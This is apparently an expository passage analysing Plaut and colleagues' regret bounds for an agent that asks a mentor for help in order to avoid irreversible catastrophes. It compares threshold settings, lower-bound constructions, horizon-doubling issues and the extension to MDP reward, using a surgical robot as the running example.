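Regret shrinks to zero only if *a* + *b* > 1, and the number of questions is sublinear only if *b* < 1 and *a* < 1/*n*. The questions caused by wrong proposals do not affect the second expression because they are always fewer than the others when *a* + *b* > 1.

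If the mentor will answer about *T*^*q* questions, it is best to set *b* = *q* and *a* = *q*/*n*, so that the random questions and the threshold questions each grow as fast as that limit allows. Regret then scales as *T*^(1 − *q*(*n*+1)/*n*). It shrinks only if *q* is greater than *n*/(*n*+1), and even as *q* approaches 1, it shrinks no faster than *T*^(−1/*n*). The table shows how regret changes with *q* for *n* = 2 and a million steps.

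| *q* | Questions | Threshold ε | Regret factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 32,000 | 0.0056 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 63,000 | 0.0040 | 0.063 |
| 0.83 | 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.032 |
| 0.90 | 250,000 | 0.0020 | 0.008 |

The published settings for *n* = 2 give a regret factor of 0.1 with 100,000 questions. On the curve, the same number of questions gives a factor of 0.032. The published factor is higher because the published threshold is looser than it needs to be. At ε = 0.01, the threshold term is only about 10,000 questions per action, so the designer could tighten the threshold considerably before these questions outnumbered the random ones.

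One point on the curve improves on both published exponents, for every *n*. It is

*a* = 2/(2*n*+1) and *b* = 2*n*/(2*n*+1).

Here *an* equals *b*, so the numbers of both kinds of question grow at the same rate, *T*^(2*n*/(2*n*+1)). Regret scales as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), which shrinks faster than the published *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). The number of questions also grows more slowly, because 2*n*/(2*n*+1) equals 1 − 1/(2*n*+1), which is smaller than the published exponent, 1 − 1/(2*n*+2).

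Plaut and colleagues say they simplified their final bounds for readability, which made the bounds slightly looser. This probably explains the gap, which hardly matters in high dimensions. Over a million steps, the number of questions falls only from 534,000 to 518,000 when *n* = 10, but from 31,600 to 10,000 when *n* = 1.

The improvement remains with the constants included. In the one-dimensional example with *L* = 0.5, the new settings are ε = 0.0001 and *k* = 10,000. The learner makes up to 2,900 wrong proposals instead of 930, because it asks less often. But each adds a tenth as much risk, so the limit on total added risk falls from 46 percentage points to 15. The limit on the total number of questions is about 33,000, slightly below the 35,000 for the published settings. At a billion steps, the limit on total added risk is 2 percentage points instead of 11.

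A designer with a fixed budget of questions can also use the theorem to decide how to divide the budget. If we ignore the questions caused by wrong proposals, the regret bound in *n* dimensions is lowest when a fraction *n*/(*n*+1) of the budget goes to random questions and the rest to questions triggered by the threshold. That fraction is half in one dimension and five-sixths in five.

### The earlier paper's settings

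In their earlier paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues reached a similar guarantee with different settings. The agent in that paper asks when the distance is greater than ε^(1/*n*), though ε itself is easy to mistake for the threshold. The paper sets ε = *T*^(−2*n*/(2*n*+1)), so the distance threshold is *T*^(−2/(2*n*+1)). For *n* = 5 and a million steps, the threshold is 0.08, while ε is about 0.0000035. An agent that used ε as its distance threshold would treat almost nothing as familiar.

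The distance threshold is the same as in the improved settings above, and regret shrinks at the same rate, *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)). But the earlier agent needs more questions because its learner has a weaker guarantee. The learner uses a version of the standard Hedge algorithm that Russo and colleagues analysed in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024). With *N* candidates and *k* random questions, its regret is of order (*T*/*k*)² log *N*, compared with (*T*/*k*) log *N* in the later paper. If the learner asks at one step in ten, log *N* is multiplied by 100 in the first case and by 10 in the second.

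The weaker guarantee is more general because *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* allows every candidate to be wrong some of the time. Both the earlier and later papers assume that the mentor's policy is in the class, so some candidate is almost always right, but only the later paper uses this assumption to get a better rate.

The table compares the settings, with values for *n* = 2 and a million steps in brackets.

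| Settings | Distance threshold | Questions | Regret factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper | *T*^(−2/(2*n*+1)) (0.004) | *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) (251,000) | *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) (0.063) |
| Later paper | *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) (0.01) | *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) (100,000) | *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) (0.10) |
| Earlier threshold, later learner | *T*^(−2/(2*n*+1)) (0.004) | *T*^(2*n*/(2*n*+1)) (63,000) | *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) (0.063) |

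The published exponents alone suggest that the later paper traded some safety for fewer questions. The last row shows that this trade was unnecessary, because the later paper's better learner works equally well with the earlier threshold.

The later paper also improves the factors that the table omits. The earlier regret bound is proportional to (*d*/σ) log *T*, and the later one to *d* log *T* + 1/σ. The later bound therefore adds the effects of a hard-to-learn policy class and an environment that concentrates its states, instead of multiplying them. If *d* = 10, σ = 0.01 and *T* is a million, the first expression is about 13,800 and the second about 240.

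### Regret as a ratio of survival chances

The bounds so far add up the gaps at individual steps. Both papers also define regret for the whole run, as the logarithm of the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. A regret of 0.1 means the agent's chance is roughly 90% of the mentor's.

Using logarithms makes the standard stricter, so the goal is no longer trivial when the mentor is almost certain to fail. Suppose the mentor has a 1% chance of completing the run safely and the agent has a 0.1% chance. The plain difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but the logarithmic regret is 2.3 because the agent is ten times less likely to succeed. The earlier paper notes that if the logarithmic regret goes to zero, so does the plain difference, though the reverse is not true.

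The logarithmic bounds have the same exponents as before, but are divided by a minimum chance of avoiding catastrophe at a single step. In the later paper, this is the minimum over all actions in all states, including actions the mentor would never take. If the least safe action has a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the bound becomes 100 times larger. If any action is certain to cause catastrophe, the bound does not apply. The paper calls this "slightly restrictive".

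The earlier paper requires a minimum chance only for the mentor's own actions, which seems much more reasonable for a competent surgeon. It also requires the distance threshold to be at most that minimum divided by 2*L*. A mistake then lowers the chance by at most half of the mentor's minimum, so the agent's chance at any step cannot fall too close to zero. The threshold shrinks as *T* grows, so every sufficiently long run meets this condition.

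### When the horizon is unknown

These settings all depend on *T*, which the designer may not know. The usual remedy is the doubling trick, which Besson and Kaufmann (2018) study in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*. The agent begins with settings for a short run. If the task outlasts that run, the agent restarts from scratch with settings for a run twice as long, and so on. Its total regret is at most the sum of the regrets from each run.

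Besson and Kaufmann prove that if an algorithm's regret is of order *T*^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, the restarted version's regret has the same order. When γ is 1/2, doubling multiplies the bound by about 3.4. The order is preserved because the final runs are so much longer than the early ones that they account for most of the total regret. The number of questions stays sublinear for the same reason. But if regret grows only as log *T*, restarting raises it to at least the order of (log *T*)².

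Both papers by Plaut and colleagues mention that doubling removes the need to know *T*. This holds for the learner's mistakes and the number of questions, but not for subconstant regret. When the regret bound shrinks as runs get longer, the early runs contribute most of the total. With the published exponent for *n* = 1, and ignoring logarithms, each run adds about 84% as much as the one before it, so the total approaches 6.3 times the first run's bound rather than zero. For *n* = 10, it approaches 32 times that bound.

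A better schedule would not solve this. Suppose the mentor always takes the safest action, so regret can never decrease. An agent that doesn't know *T* behaves the same way in its first 100 steps whether the run lasts 100 steps or a million. If it takes more risk than the mentor in those steps, the extra risk adds to its regret in every longer run. Its regret can therefore go to zero only if it never takes any extra risk.

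This is also why the agent can't start with a loose threshold and tighten it later. A one-dimensional run needs ε = 0.01 for 10,000 steps and 0.001 for a million. If a hospital sets up its robot for the shorter run and then extends it, each mistake before the extension could have done ten times as much harm as the longer run allows. Tightening the threshold then protects later patients but can't reduce the risk the robot has already taken.

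If the horizon is uncertain, it is safer to overestimate it. The limit on total risk for a million steps also covers a run that stops after 10,000, because the risk from those steps is part of the million-step total. But overestimating the horizon gives the mentor more work. In the first 10,000 steps of the one-dimensional example with two actions, an agent set up for a million steps may ask up to 2,000 threshold questions and about 300 random ones, while an agent set up for 10,000 steps may ask up to 200 threshold questions and about 1,000 random ones. These counts exclude questions caused by wrong proposals.

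For a task with no planned end, a designer can use doubling and keep the total risk below a fixed level by making the initial run very long. With *n* = 1 and an initial run of 100 million steps, the regret factor for that run is 0.01, and the total over all later runs stays below about 0.063. The agent could also keep its stored answers when it restarts, because the mentor's policy is fixed and the answers remain valid. It would then need to ask only about states that the stricter threshold makes unfamiliar again.

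## Why asking too rarely is bound to fail in the worst case

The guarantees in the previous section require the mentor's policy to come from a class that is not too hard to learn. In their earlier paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues show that without this requirement, no threshold or other rule for deciding when to ask can work. If the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, for every sufficiently long run there is a task in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe (Theorem 4.1 and its corollary). This is true even if the mentor is perfectly safe, local generalization holds, and each state is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe approaches 1, and the logarithmic regret grows without limit.

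### A task made of independent sections

The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into *f* equal sections. A coin flip for each section decides which of two actions is right there. The right action is safe. The wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability *L* times the distance from the state to the nearer edge of its section, so its risk is zero at the edges, *L*/(2*f*) at the midpoint and *L*/(4*f*) on average.

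Local generalization holds only if the risk falls to zero at the edges of each section. If the mentor's action in state *s*′ is wrong in state *s*, then *s*′ is in another section and is at least as far from *s* as the nearer edge is. The loss from copying the action is at most *L* times the distance between the two states. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the right action in one section doesn't constrain the right action in the next.

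The agent therefore learns nothing about any other section from the mentor's answer. Wherever it has not asked, it can only guess, and on average half of its guesses are wrong. It cannot learn from catastrophes either, since the first one ends the run. If an agent does badly on average over all possible coin flips, it must do at least that badly on at least one outcome of the flips, and that outcome gives the task the theorem requires.

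### How many sections the proof needs

There must be more sections than the agent can ask about, or it could learn the correct action everywhere by asking once in each. But with too many sections, each is so narrow that a wrong action does almost no harm.

Suppose the agent asks *Q* questions. At least a fraction 1 − *Q*/*f* of the sections then have no answer, and the agent is wrong on about half of its steps there. The total added risk is roughly

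(1 − *Q*/*f*) · *LT*/(8*f*).

The table applies this estimate to a run of a million steps with *L* = 1 and 1,000 questions. The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 100% in every row.

| Sections *f* | Share of sections with an answer | Average risk of a wrong action | Total added risk | Agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.00025 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.000125 | 31 | practically 0 |
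| 31,600 | 3% | 0.0000079 | 3.8 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.0000025 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.00000025 | 0.125 | 88% |

In the last row, where *f* = *T*, the agent still guesses at nearly every step, but the total added risk is only about *L*/8, however long the run is. For the risk to grow without limit, *f* must grow more slowly than *T* while staying well above the number of questions.

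Plaut and colleagues choose *f* = √(*QT*), which satisfies both conditions whenever *Q* grows more slowly than *T*. In this example, it gives about 31,600 sections. The agent guesses wrong about 484,000 times, with an average risk of 0.0000079 each time. These risks add up to 3.8, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about *e*^(−3.8), or 2%. No single mistake adds more than 0.000016 to the total, so the failure comes from the number of mistakes.

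The 2% is an estimate. The formal proof uses looser constants, and for these numbers it guarantees only that the agent's chance is at most about 82%. The difference disappears in the limit because the added risk grows as *L*√(*T*/*Q*) in both the estimate and the proof.

A familiarity threshold does not help here. The published setting for a one-dimensional run of this length is 0.001, which is about 32 times the width of a section. Once the agent has stored a few answers in an area, it has examples of both actions within 0.001 of nearly every state, so nearly every proposal passes the test. Distinguishing the sections would require a threshold of about 0.00003 and tens of thousands of questions.

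### A sharper version of the bound

The table also suggests that the proof understates the problem. The added risk is highest, at roughly *LT*/(32*Q*), when there are about twice as many sections as questions. This peak grows in proportion to *T*/*Q* rather than its square root. Plaut and colleagues do not need the faster rate, because their theorem only requires growth without limit.

With this choice of *f*, even asking at a fixed share of steps may not be enough. If *L* = 1 and the agent asks at 1% of steps, the total added risk is about 3 at any horizon, so the agent has about a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

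In one dimension, a simple agent comes within a constant factor of this limit. It asks whenever no stored state is within ε, and otherwise copies the nearest answer. Its stored states are all more than ε apart, so it asks at most about 1/ε questions. Each step adds at most *L*ε to the risk, for a total of at most about *LT*/*Q*. The trade-off in one dimension is therefore known up to a factor of about 32 for a mentor whose policy could be anything.

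More coordinates make the problem harder. If the states lie in a unit square, the sections become small squares, and a wrong action in a square of side *w* has an average risk of *Lw*/6. Suppose the agent asks 100,000 questions in a million steps, as the published settings for *n* = 2 suggest. With a million small squares and *L* = 1, the added risk is at least 50, even if the agent saves its questions for the most dangerous states. In one dimension, the same number of questions would keep the added risk from this construction to about 0.3.

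### How realistic the worst case is

In the theorem, the mentor's policy has to become more intricate as the planned run gets longer. If the number of sections stayed at 31,600, an agent with a trillion steps could ask in every section and still ask on a negligible share of steps. The theorem therefore does not describe one mentor who defeats every agent on runs of any length.

A policy can have many separate regions without switching often along any one coordinate. A surgeon's decisions seem unlikely to switch 31,600 times along a single measurement with no pattern, but dividing each of ten coordinates into only three ranges gives 59,049 regions. If the right action in each region were unrelated to the others, an agent that could ask 1,000 questions would learn the right action in fewer than 2% of the regions. The lack of any pattern across regions makes the task hopeless. Real mentors presumably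 do follow patterns, but the agent still has to know which kinds to consider.

### Assumptions that rule out the construction

Plaut and colleagues avoid this result by assuming either that the mentor's policy comes from a class with finite Littlestone dimension, or that it comes from a class with finite VC dimension and the states are smooth. Smoothness alone is not enough, because the states in the construction are uniform and therefore as smooth as possible. The construction still leads to failure because its policy class allows every pattern of actions across the *f* sections. The class therefore has VC dimension at least *f*, which grows without limit as the horizon does.

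The limit on wrong proposals is much lower if the agent knows that the mentor follows a simple pattern. Suppose it knows that the mentor goes left below some section edge and right above it. With 31,600 sections, only 31,601 policies fit this pattern, and the weighted learner from the previous sections would make at most about 16 wrong proposals if it heard every answer. Without that knowledge, there are 2^31,600 possible policies, and the limit is about 35,000.

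### Failure without local generalization

Even with a limited policy class, the problem remains impossible without local generalization, when any action that differs from the mentor's may be fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove this (Theorem E.2) with uniform states and a mentor who takes one action inside some interval and the other action everywhere else. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 2.

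The proof places the interval in one of *f* sections, chosen at random. With 31,600 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has at most about a 3% chance of ever asking in that section, which it can expect to visit about 32 times in a million steps. If it always takes the usual action in sections where it has not asked, its first visit to the section with the interval is fatal. If it tries the other action in a section where it has not asked, that section is almost certainly the wrong one, and the action is fatal. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 3%, and this falls to zero as the horizon *T* grows, provided the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*.

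The agent in the previous sections therefore needs both a learnable policy class and local generalization. A single mistake ends the run if the agent lacks local generalization. If the policy class isn't learnable, the agent makes nearly half a million small mistakes, which together almost certainly end the run.

### Finite VC dimension with adversarial states

It is still unknown whether finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary can choose every state freely. It is not enough in standard online learning, because an adversary can close in on an unknown cutoff. The mentor problem may be easier, since mistakes near a cutoff do little harm under local generalization.

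Plaut and colleagues show that this is true for policies on a line that switch between actions a limited number of times. Their algorithm divides the line into buckets of length 1/*g*. It asks the first time a state falls in a bucket, then reuses the answer there. After a bucket has handled *T*/*g* steps, the algorithm splits it in half. The half that contains the stored answer keeps using it, and the algorithm asks again the first time a state falls in the other half.

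Mistakes can occur only in a bucket that contains a switch. If the adversary keeps choosing states in that bucket, the bucket keeps splitting, so further mistakes must be closer to the stored answer and do less harm. For a policy with at most *K* stretches of constant action, the total added risk is at most 2*LKT*/*g*², and the agent asks at most (*D* + 4)*g* questions, where *D* is the largest distance between visited states. With *T* = 1,000,000, *g* = 31,600, *L* = 1, *D* = 1 and a single cutoff (*K* = 2), the added risk is at most 0.4 percentage points and the agent asks at most 158,000 questions, or 16% of steps.

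This method does not extend easily to more coordinates. On a line, a single cutoff lies inside only one bucket, but in a square, the boundary between two actions can pass through a whole row of buckets. The algorithm also needs direct access to the encoding. Plaut and colleagues present it only to show that some classes that are not learnable in the standard model are learnable with a mentor.

Another approach replaces smoothness with a different limit on the environment. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) proves that in standard online learning, finite VC dimension is enough if the learner has a simulator that approximates the process generating the states, even if the states otherwise depend on one another in any way. Average regret still goes to zero if the simulator's error, measured over the whole sequence of states, grows more slowly than *T*. This could be useful for a surgical robot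 whose designers can simulate operations but cannot guarantee that the states are smooth. However, the proof assumes the learner receives every answer, so it would need to be adapted for an agent that asks only occasionally.

### Whether the published rates are the best possible

The impossibility theorem gives only a weak lower bound on how many questions an agent needs when the mentor's policy class is limited. If the class has VC dimension *d*, the construction can use only about *d* sections, so it shows only that the agent needs at least on the order of *d* questions, which does not grow with *T*. The best upper bound in the previous section grows as *T*^(2*n*/(2*n*+1)), and Plaut and colleagues do not give a matching lower bound.

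In some easy cases, an agent can ask far less often. Suppose states are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the mentor goes left below a single cutoff and right above it. The agent needs to ask only when a state falls between the highest state where the mentor went left and the lowest where the mentor went right. It never makes a mistake, because the mentor's action is certain everywhere else. The gap shrinks quickly, so over a million steps the agent asks about 28 questions on average, compared with the roughly 35,000 allowed by the bound for the published settings.

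*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar idea in more dimensions. The agent classifies independent random inputs, and at each step it either incurs a penalty to call an expert or guesses without feedback. For each label, it draws the smallest convex region around the known inputs with that label, and it calls the expert when a new input lies outside all of these regions. For inputs with *n* coordinates, regret is of order (log *T*)^*n* when the run is long enough. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve a better order for *n* = 1.

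This is the closest result to a matching bound for the mentor problem, but its setting is easier because the inputs always come from the same distribution. A surgical robot's states depend on its earlier actions, and the smoothness assumption allows for this. High dimensions also remain difficult, since for a million steps (log *T*)^*n* grows from about 14 when *n* = 1 to about 500,000 when *n* = 5.

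## From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward over a long run

The bounds so far limit only the risk of catastrophe, and a surgical robot could avoid causing surgical accidents by never operating. A hospital also wants the robot to operate about as well as the doctor. Plaut and colleagues prove that their agent achieves this with the same threshold and no change to the algorithm. Their proof covers MDPs with infinitely many states in which some moves are irreversible and nothing ever returns the agent to the start.

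### Comparing two separate runs

Regret in the MDP again compares separate *T*-step runs of the mentor and the agent from the same starting state. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let *u*ₜ be the mentor's state at step *t*, *s*ₜ the agent's state, and *a*ₜ the agent's action. With π(*s*) as the mentor's action in state *s*,

regret = E[Σ *r*(*u*ₜ, π(*u*ₜ))] − E[Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)].

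The proof needs a stronger form of local generalization, which applies to the transition function *P* as well as to the risk of catastrophe. Copying the mentor's action from a nearby state must barely change what happens next:

‖*P*(*s*, π(*s*)) − *P*(*s*, π(*s*′))‖ ≤ *L* · ‖*s* − *s*′‖.

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of next states. With *L* = 0.5, copying an action from a state 0.01 away changes the probability of any outcome by at most half a percentage point.

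### State-based and action-based regret

Plaut and colleagues split the regret by adding and subtracting one quantity, E[Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, π(*s*ₜ))]. This is the reward that the mentor's actions would earn at each step in the states the agent actually reached. The two parts are

- state-based regret, E[Σ *r*(*u*ₜ, π(*u*ₜ))] − E[Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, π(*s*ₜ))], which measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's;
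- action-based regret, E[Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, π(*s*ₜ))] − E[Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], which measures how much worse the agent acts in the states it reaches.

In Heaven or Hell, an agent that goes to Hell has a state-based regret of *T* − 1 but an action-based regret of 0, because even the mentor could not earn any reward there.

Action-based regret is easy to bound. If rewards also satisfy local generalization, each mistake that passes the familiarity test reduces immediate reward by at most *L*ε, so the total reduction has the same bound as catastrophe regret.

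The bound on state-based regret comes from tracking the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the mentor's and the agent's chances of being in that set at a given step. This gap starts at zero and doesn't grow when the agent takes the mentor's action. A mistake that passes the test adds at most *L*ε. If the learner makes at most *R* wrong proposals in expectation, the gap never exceeds *L*ε*R*, the same bound as for catastrophe regret. A gap of that size can reduce reward by at most *L*ε*R* at each step, or *T* · *L*ε*R* over the whole run.

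Together, the two parts give Theorem 8. If an algorithm's catastrophe regret is at most some bound for every suitable μ, its regret in the MDP is at most (*T* + 1) times that bound.

The idle robot is not a counterexample because catastrophe regret must be low for every suitable μ. The proof lets μ be the probability that the next state falls in some chosen set, so a "catastrophe" is any landing outside that set. The set might contain the states in which the surgeon has closed the incision. The doctor reaches those states and the idle robot does not, so the robot has high catastrophe regret for that μ even though it has harmed nobody. Matching the mentor's chances of reaching every set of states ensures good performance, while avoiding one kind of disaster does not.

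### Why a small risk costs so much reward

Suppose that at step 10 of a million-step run, the robot makes a mistake that raises the chance of an irreversible failure by half a percentage point. The mistake reduces immediate reward by at most 1. But at each of the remaining 999,990 steps, the robot is half a percentage point more likely than the doctor to be stuck with zero reward. If the doctor would earn 1 per step, the expected loss is about 5,000.

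A bound that depends only on total risk therefore can't improve much on the factor of *T*. An agent that takes all its extra risk at the first step can lose almost *T* times that risk, and spreading the risk evenly over the run only halves the loss.

This is also why sublinear catastrophe regret is not enough. If the total extra risk stayed at 5% regardless of the run's length, the agent could lose about 5% of the mentor's reward on every long run, and its average regret would not go to zero. So the total risk has to shrink as *T* grows, even when the designer cares only about average reward.

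Theorem 9 removes the requirement that rewards satisfy local generalization. A wrong action can reduce immediate reward by at most 1, so action-based regret is at most the number of wrong actions, and the full bound becomes *R* + *T* · *L*ε*R*. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a million steps and *L* = 0.5, the extra *R* is about 930, while the other term is about 460,000. A task can therefore give a sudden bonus, such as a reward for finishing an operation, without weakening the guarantee much.

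The factor of *T* also depends on there being no resets. If every operation lasted 100 steps and the next one started fresh regardless of what had happened, a mistake could spoil at most 100 steps. The same argument would then give a factor of 101 instead of *T* + 1, and the bound in this example would fall from about 460,000 to about 47 (if rewards satisfy local generalization). A designer whose task resets should take advantage of the resets instead of treating the whole run as irreversible.

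### When two safe actions lead to different places

The condition on transitions is much more demanding than the earlier condition on risk. For example, suppose a robotic car's mentor steers left when an obstacle is slightly right of centre and right when it is slightly left of centre. Near the centre, both actions are equally safe, so copying the wrong one does no harm. But the car ends up on a different side of the obstacle. The total variation distance is therefore close to 1 however close the two states are, so no finite *L* satisfies the condition.

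For risk, an optimal mentor solves this problem, because it switches between actions where both are about equally safe. This argument doesn't apply to transitions, since two actions can be equally good and still have different effects.

A standard identity in reinforcement learning suggests that a weaker condition would be enough. Let *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) be the expected total reward from step *t* onwards if the agent takes action *a* now and the mentor takes over afterwards. The regret in the MDP equals the expected sum, over the agent's steps, of *Q*ₜ(*s*ₜ, π(*s*ₜ)) − *Q*ₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Dividing *Q*ₜ by *T* gives a number between 0 and 1, which can be used as μ. If *Q*ₜ/*T* satisfies local generalization, the regret is at most *T* times the bound on catastrophe regret. In the car example, passing on either side has nearly the same value, so the condition can hold.

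Plaut and colleagues' decomposition uses only short-term rewards. They contrast it with methods based on such value functions and say neither is necessarily better. Here, the value-based condition seems more realistic, because it ignores differences between outcomes when those differences don't affect later reward.

### The final guarantee

Theorem 10 combines these results with the published settings for ε and *k*, the expected number of random questions. The regret is of order

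*L* · *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) · (*d* log *T* + 1/σ),

and the expected number of questions is of order

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) · (*d* + 1/σ + *D*^*n*).

As before, *n* is the state dimension, *d* is the dimension of the policy class, and *D* is the largest distance between visited states, with *D*^*n* averaged over runs. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, the 1/σ terms disappear. Both expressions grow more slowly than *T*, so over long enough runs the agent earns nearly the mentor's average reward and rarely asks for help. To Plaut and colleagues' knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for MDPs with irreversible moves and infinitely many states.

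The tighter threshold settings derived earlier also improve this result. With ε = *T*^(−2/(2*n*+1)) and *k* = *T*^(2*n*/(2*n*+1)), Theorems 5 and 9 give a regret and a number of questions that both grow as *T*^(2*n*/(2*n*+1)), apart from the same factors. Within this family of settings, lowering either exponent would raise the other.

### The concrete algorithm

The theorem holds for any default learner that makes few enough mistakes. Algorithm 3 in the paper is one complete version for two actions and smooth states, combining the familiarity test with the weighted learner from the earlier sections. The learner's candidates form a policy cover, meaning that every policy the mentor might follow is close to at least one of them.

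The policy cover makes this version impractical because the agent has to consult every candidate at every step. When *d* = 1, a million-step run may need 41 million candidates, which would require about 4 × 10^13 evaluations in total. When *d* = 2, storing one eight-byte weight per candidate would take about 13 petabytes. Plaut and colleagues point to existing techniques that avoid building such a cover explicitly, but leave their use to future work.

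A designer could replace this learner with a neural network and keep the familiarity test. The bound *R* + *T* · *L*ε*R* would still apply, but *R* would have no proven limit and would have to be estimated from data. The random questions can provide that estimate because they do not depend on the state. If a trained network proposes the wrong action on 3 of 1,000 random questions, it will make roughly 3,000 wrong proposals in a million similar steps. With *L* = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the limit on total added risk would then be about 1.5, which guarantees nothing. An error rate of 0.3% is therefore far too high for a run of this length at that threshold.

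### How long a run must be for the bound to mean anything

Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed *T*. A bound above *T* therefore gives no information. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, finds where the bound in Theorem 10 becomes informative. It sets *L* and *d* to 1, ignores 1/σ, and sets all other constants to 1. The bound is then below *T* when

*T*^(1/(2*n*+2)) > log *T*,

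where the logarithm is natural. The table shows roughly how long the run must be, leaving aside runs of only a few steps.

| State dimension *n* | Bound below *T*, published settings | Bound below 10% of *T*, published settings | Bound below *T*, tighter settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500 | 2 billion | 90 |
| 2 | 24 million | 2 × 10^15 | 330,000 |
| 5 | 9 × 10^19 | 7 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^17 |
| 10 | 10^44 | 4 × 10^70 | 4 × 10^41 |

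A robot that makes ten decisions a second would take about four weeks to make 24 million decisions and about 280 billion years to make 9 × 10^19. The tighter settings help a lot in one or two dimensions, but not enough to matter in five.

These figures are optimistic because they ignore 1/σ. In an MDP, smoothness limits how precisely the current state and action can determine the next state. Physical systems usually change only a little from one step to the next, so their next states are highly concentrated. Suppose each action leaves every coordinate within a range one tenth as wide as the whole space, and the robot can reach every part of the space. There are then 10^*n* separate regions, and any baseline distribution gives at least one of them a probability of at most 10^(−*n*). So 1/σ is at least 100 for *n* = 2 and at least 100,000 for *n* = 5. Under the published settings, including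 1/σ raises the shortest informative run length from 24 million to about 5 trillion steps for *n* = 2, and to about 10^60 for *n* = 5.

### What a designer can take from the guarantee

These figures come from a bound that covers the worst environment meeting the assumptions. A real task may be much easier, so the agent could still perform well on shorter runs. But for a robot with five or more state coordinates, the theorem alone gives no reason to expect good performance within any realistic working life, so evidence for that would have to come from testing.

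The result is more useful as a guide to design. It shows that a threshold chosen for safety can also secure reward, so the designer does not need separate rules for the two. It also identifies the product *L*ε*R* as the quantity to reduce. Like the catastrophe bounds, the guarantee covers every suitable reward at once, so a hospital could apply it to both patient survival and operating time.

Restarting with doubled horizons fails here too when *T* is unknown. If a loose threshold in an early run gives the robot a 2% extra chance of entering a permanent trap, it may lose about 2% of the mentor's reward in every later run. Its regret then grows in proportion to *T*, however carefully the robot behaves afterwards.

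### Starting from recorded data

Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from offline data (data recorded before the run) could significantly improve the bounds, but they do not prove how large the improvement would be.

The designer could load recordings of the mentor at work into the agent's memory before its first decision. Many states would then be familiar, so tightening ε would lead to fewer additional questions to the mentor.

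How much this helps depends on where the recorded states lie. In a five-dimensional space with coordinates from 0 to 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has about 10^10 points, so no hospital could record an answer near every state. Operations probably occupy only a small part of that space, and recordings would concentrate there and help as long as the robot stayed in that region. After an unusual mistake, the robot might reach states that no competent surgeon had ever been in, and then have to ask as often as before.

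The recordings should also come from a mentor with a consistent policy. If two surgeons choose different actions in similar states, the memory will contain examples of both. The familiarity test would then accept either action, even if switching between the surgeons' plans halfway through an operation is dangerous.

### Earlier results for irreversible or continuous environments

Earlier work usually dealt with either irreversible moves or continuous states, but not both. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) allows irreversible moves in a finite set of states. Its agent requests a different kind of help, a rollout that shows what happens when a policy it specifies runs from the current state. In a large class of MDPs, the agent achieves what the paper calls an "active regret" of order √*T* while requesting only on the order of log *T* transitions from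 rollouts. In small grid worlds, it also outperformed R-Max and UCRL, two standard algorithms that explore without help.

These rates are far better than *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), but they depend on a parameter, γ*, which roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues point out that this dependence makes both the regret bound and the number of rollouts linear in the worst case. The regret bound is also proportional to the number of states. Dividing each of five coordinates into ten ranges gives 100,000 states, so discretising a continuous problem would bring back the exponential dependence on dimension.

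The form of help also matters, because a mentor who demonstrates single actions only has to know what to do next. A doctor can do this during an operation. Rollouts would require a reliable simulator, since nobody can try out a whole policy on the patient and then undo it. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning also relies on an advisor, but it too assumes finitely many states.

*Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner and Ryabko, 2013) shows that an agent can achieve regret of order *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) without any help when states are continuous and errors are recoverable. The exponent is the same as in Theorem 10, but the paper measures regret against the best policy rather than a mentor. The agent divides each coordinate into *g* intervals and pools its observations within each of the resulting *g*^*n* cells. It then follows the policy that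 would earn the most in the most favourable MDP compatible with those observations.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, their regret bound is

*g*^*n* · √*T* + *T*/*g*.

The first term comes from learning about all the cells, and the second is the error from treating different states in a cell as the same. Setting *g* = *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)) makes the terms equal. For two dimensions and a million steps, this gives ten intervals per coordinate, and each term is 100,000.

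The matching exponents are partly a coincidence, since the tighter threshold settings give a smaller exponent for the mentor problem. Ortner and Ryabko's agent is optimistic about unfamiliar states, so it explores an action whose effects might be very good, whereas the agent with the familiarity test defers to the mentor when an action has no nearby support. Optimism is reasonable under Ortner and Ryabko's assumption that the best achievable average reward does not depend on the starting state. Heaven or Hell violates that assumption, because the best average is 1 from Heaven and 0 from Hell.

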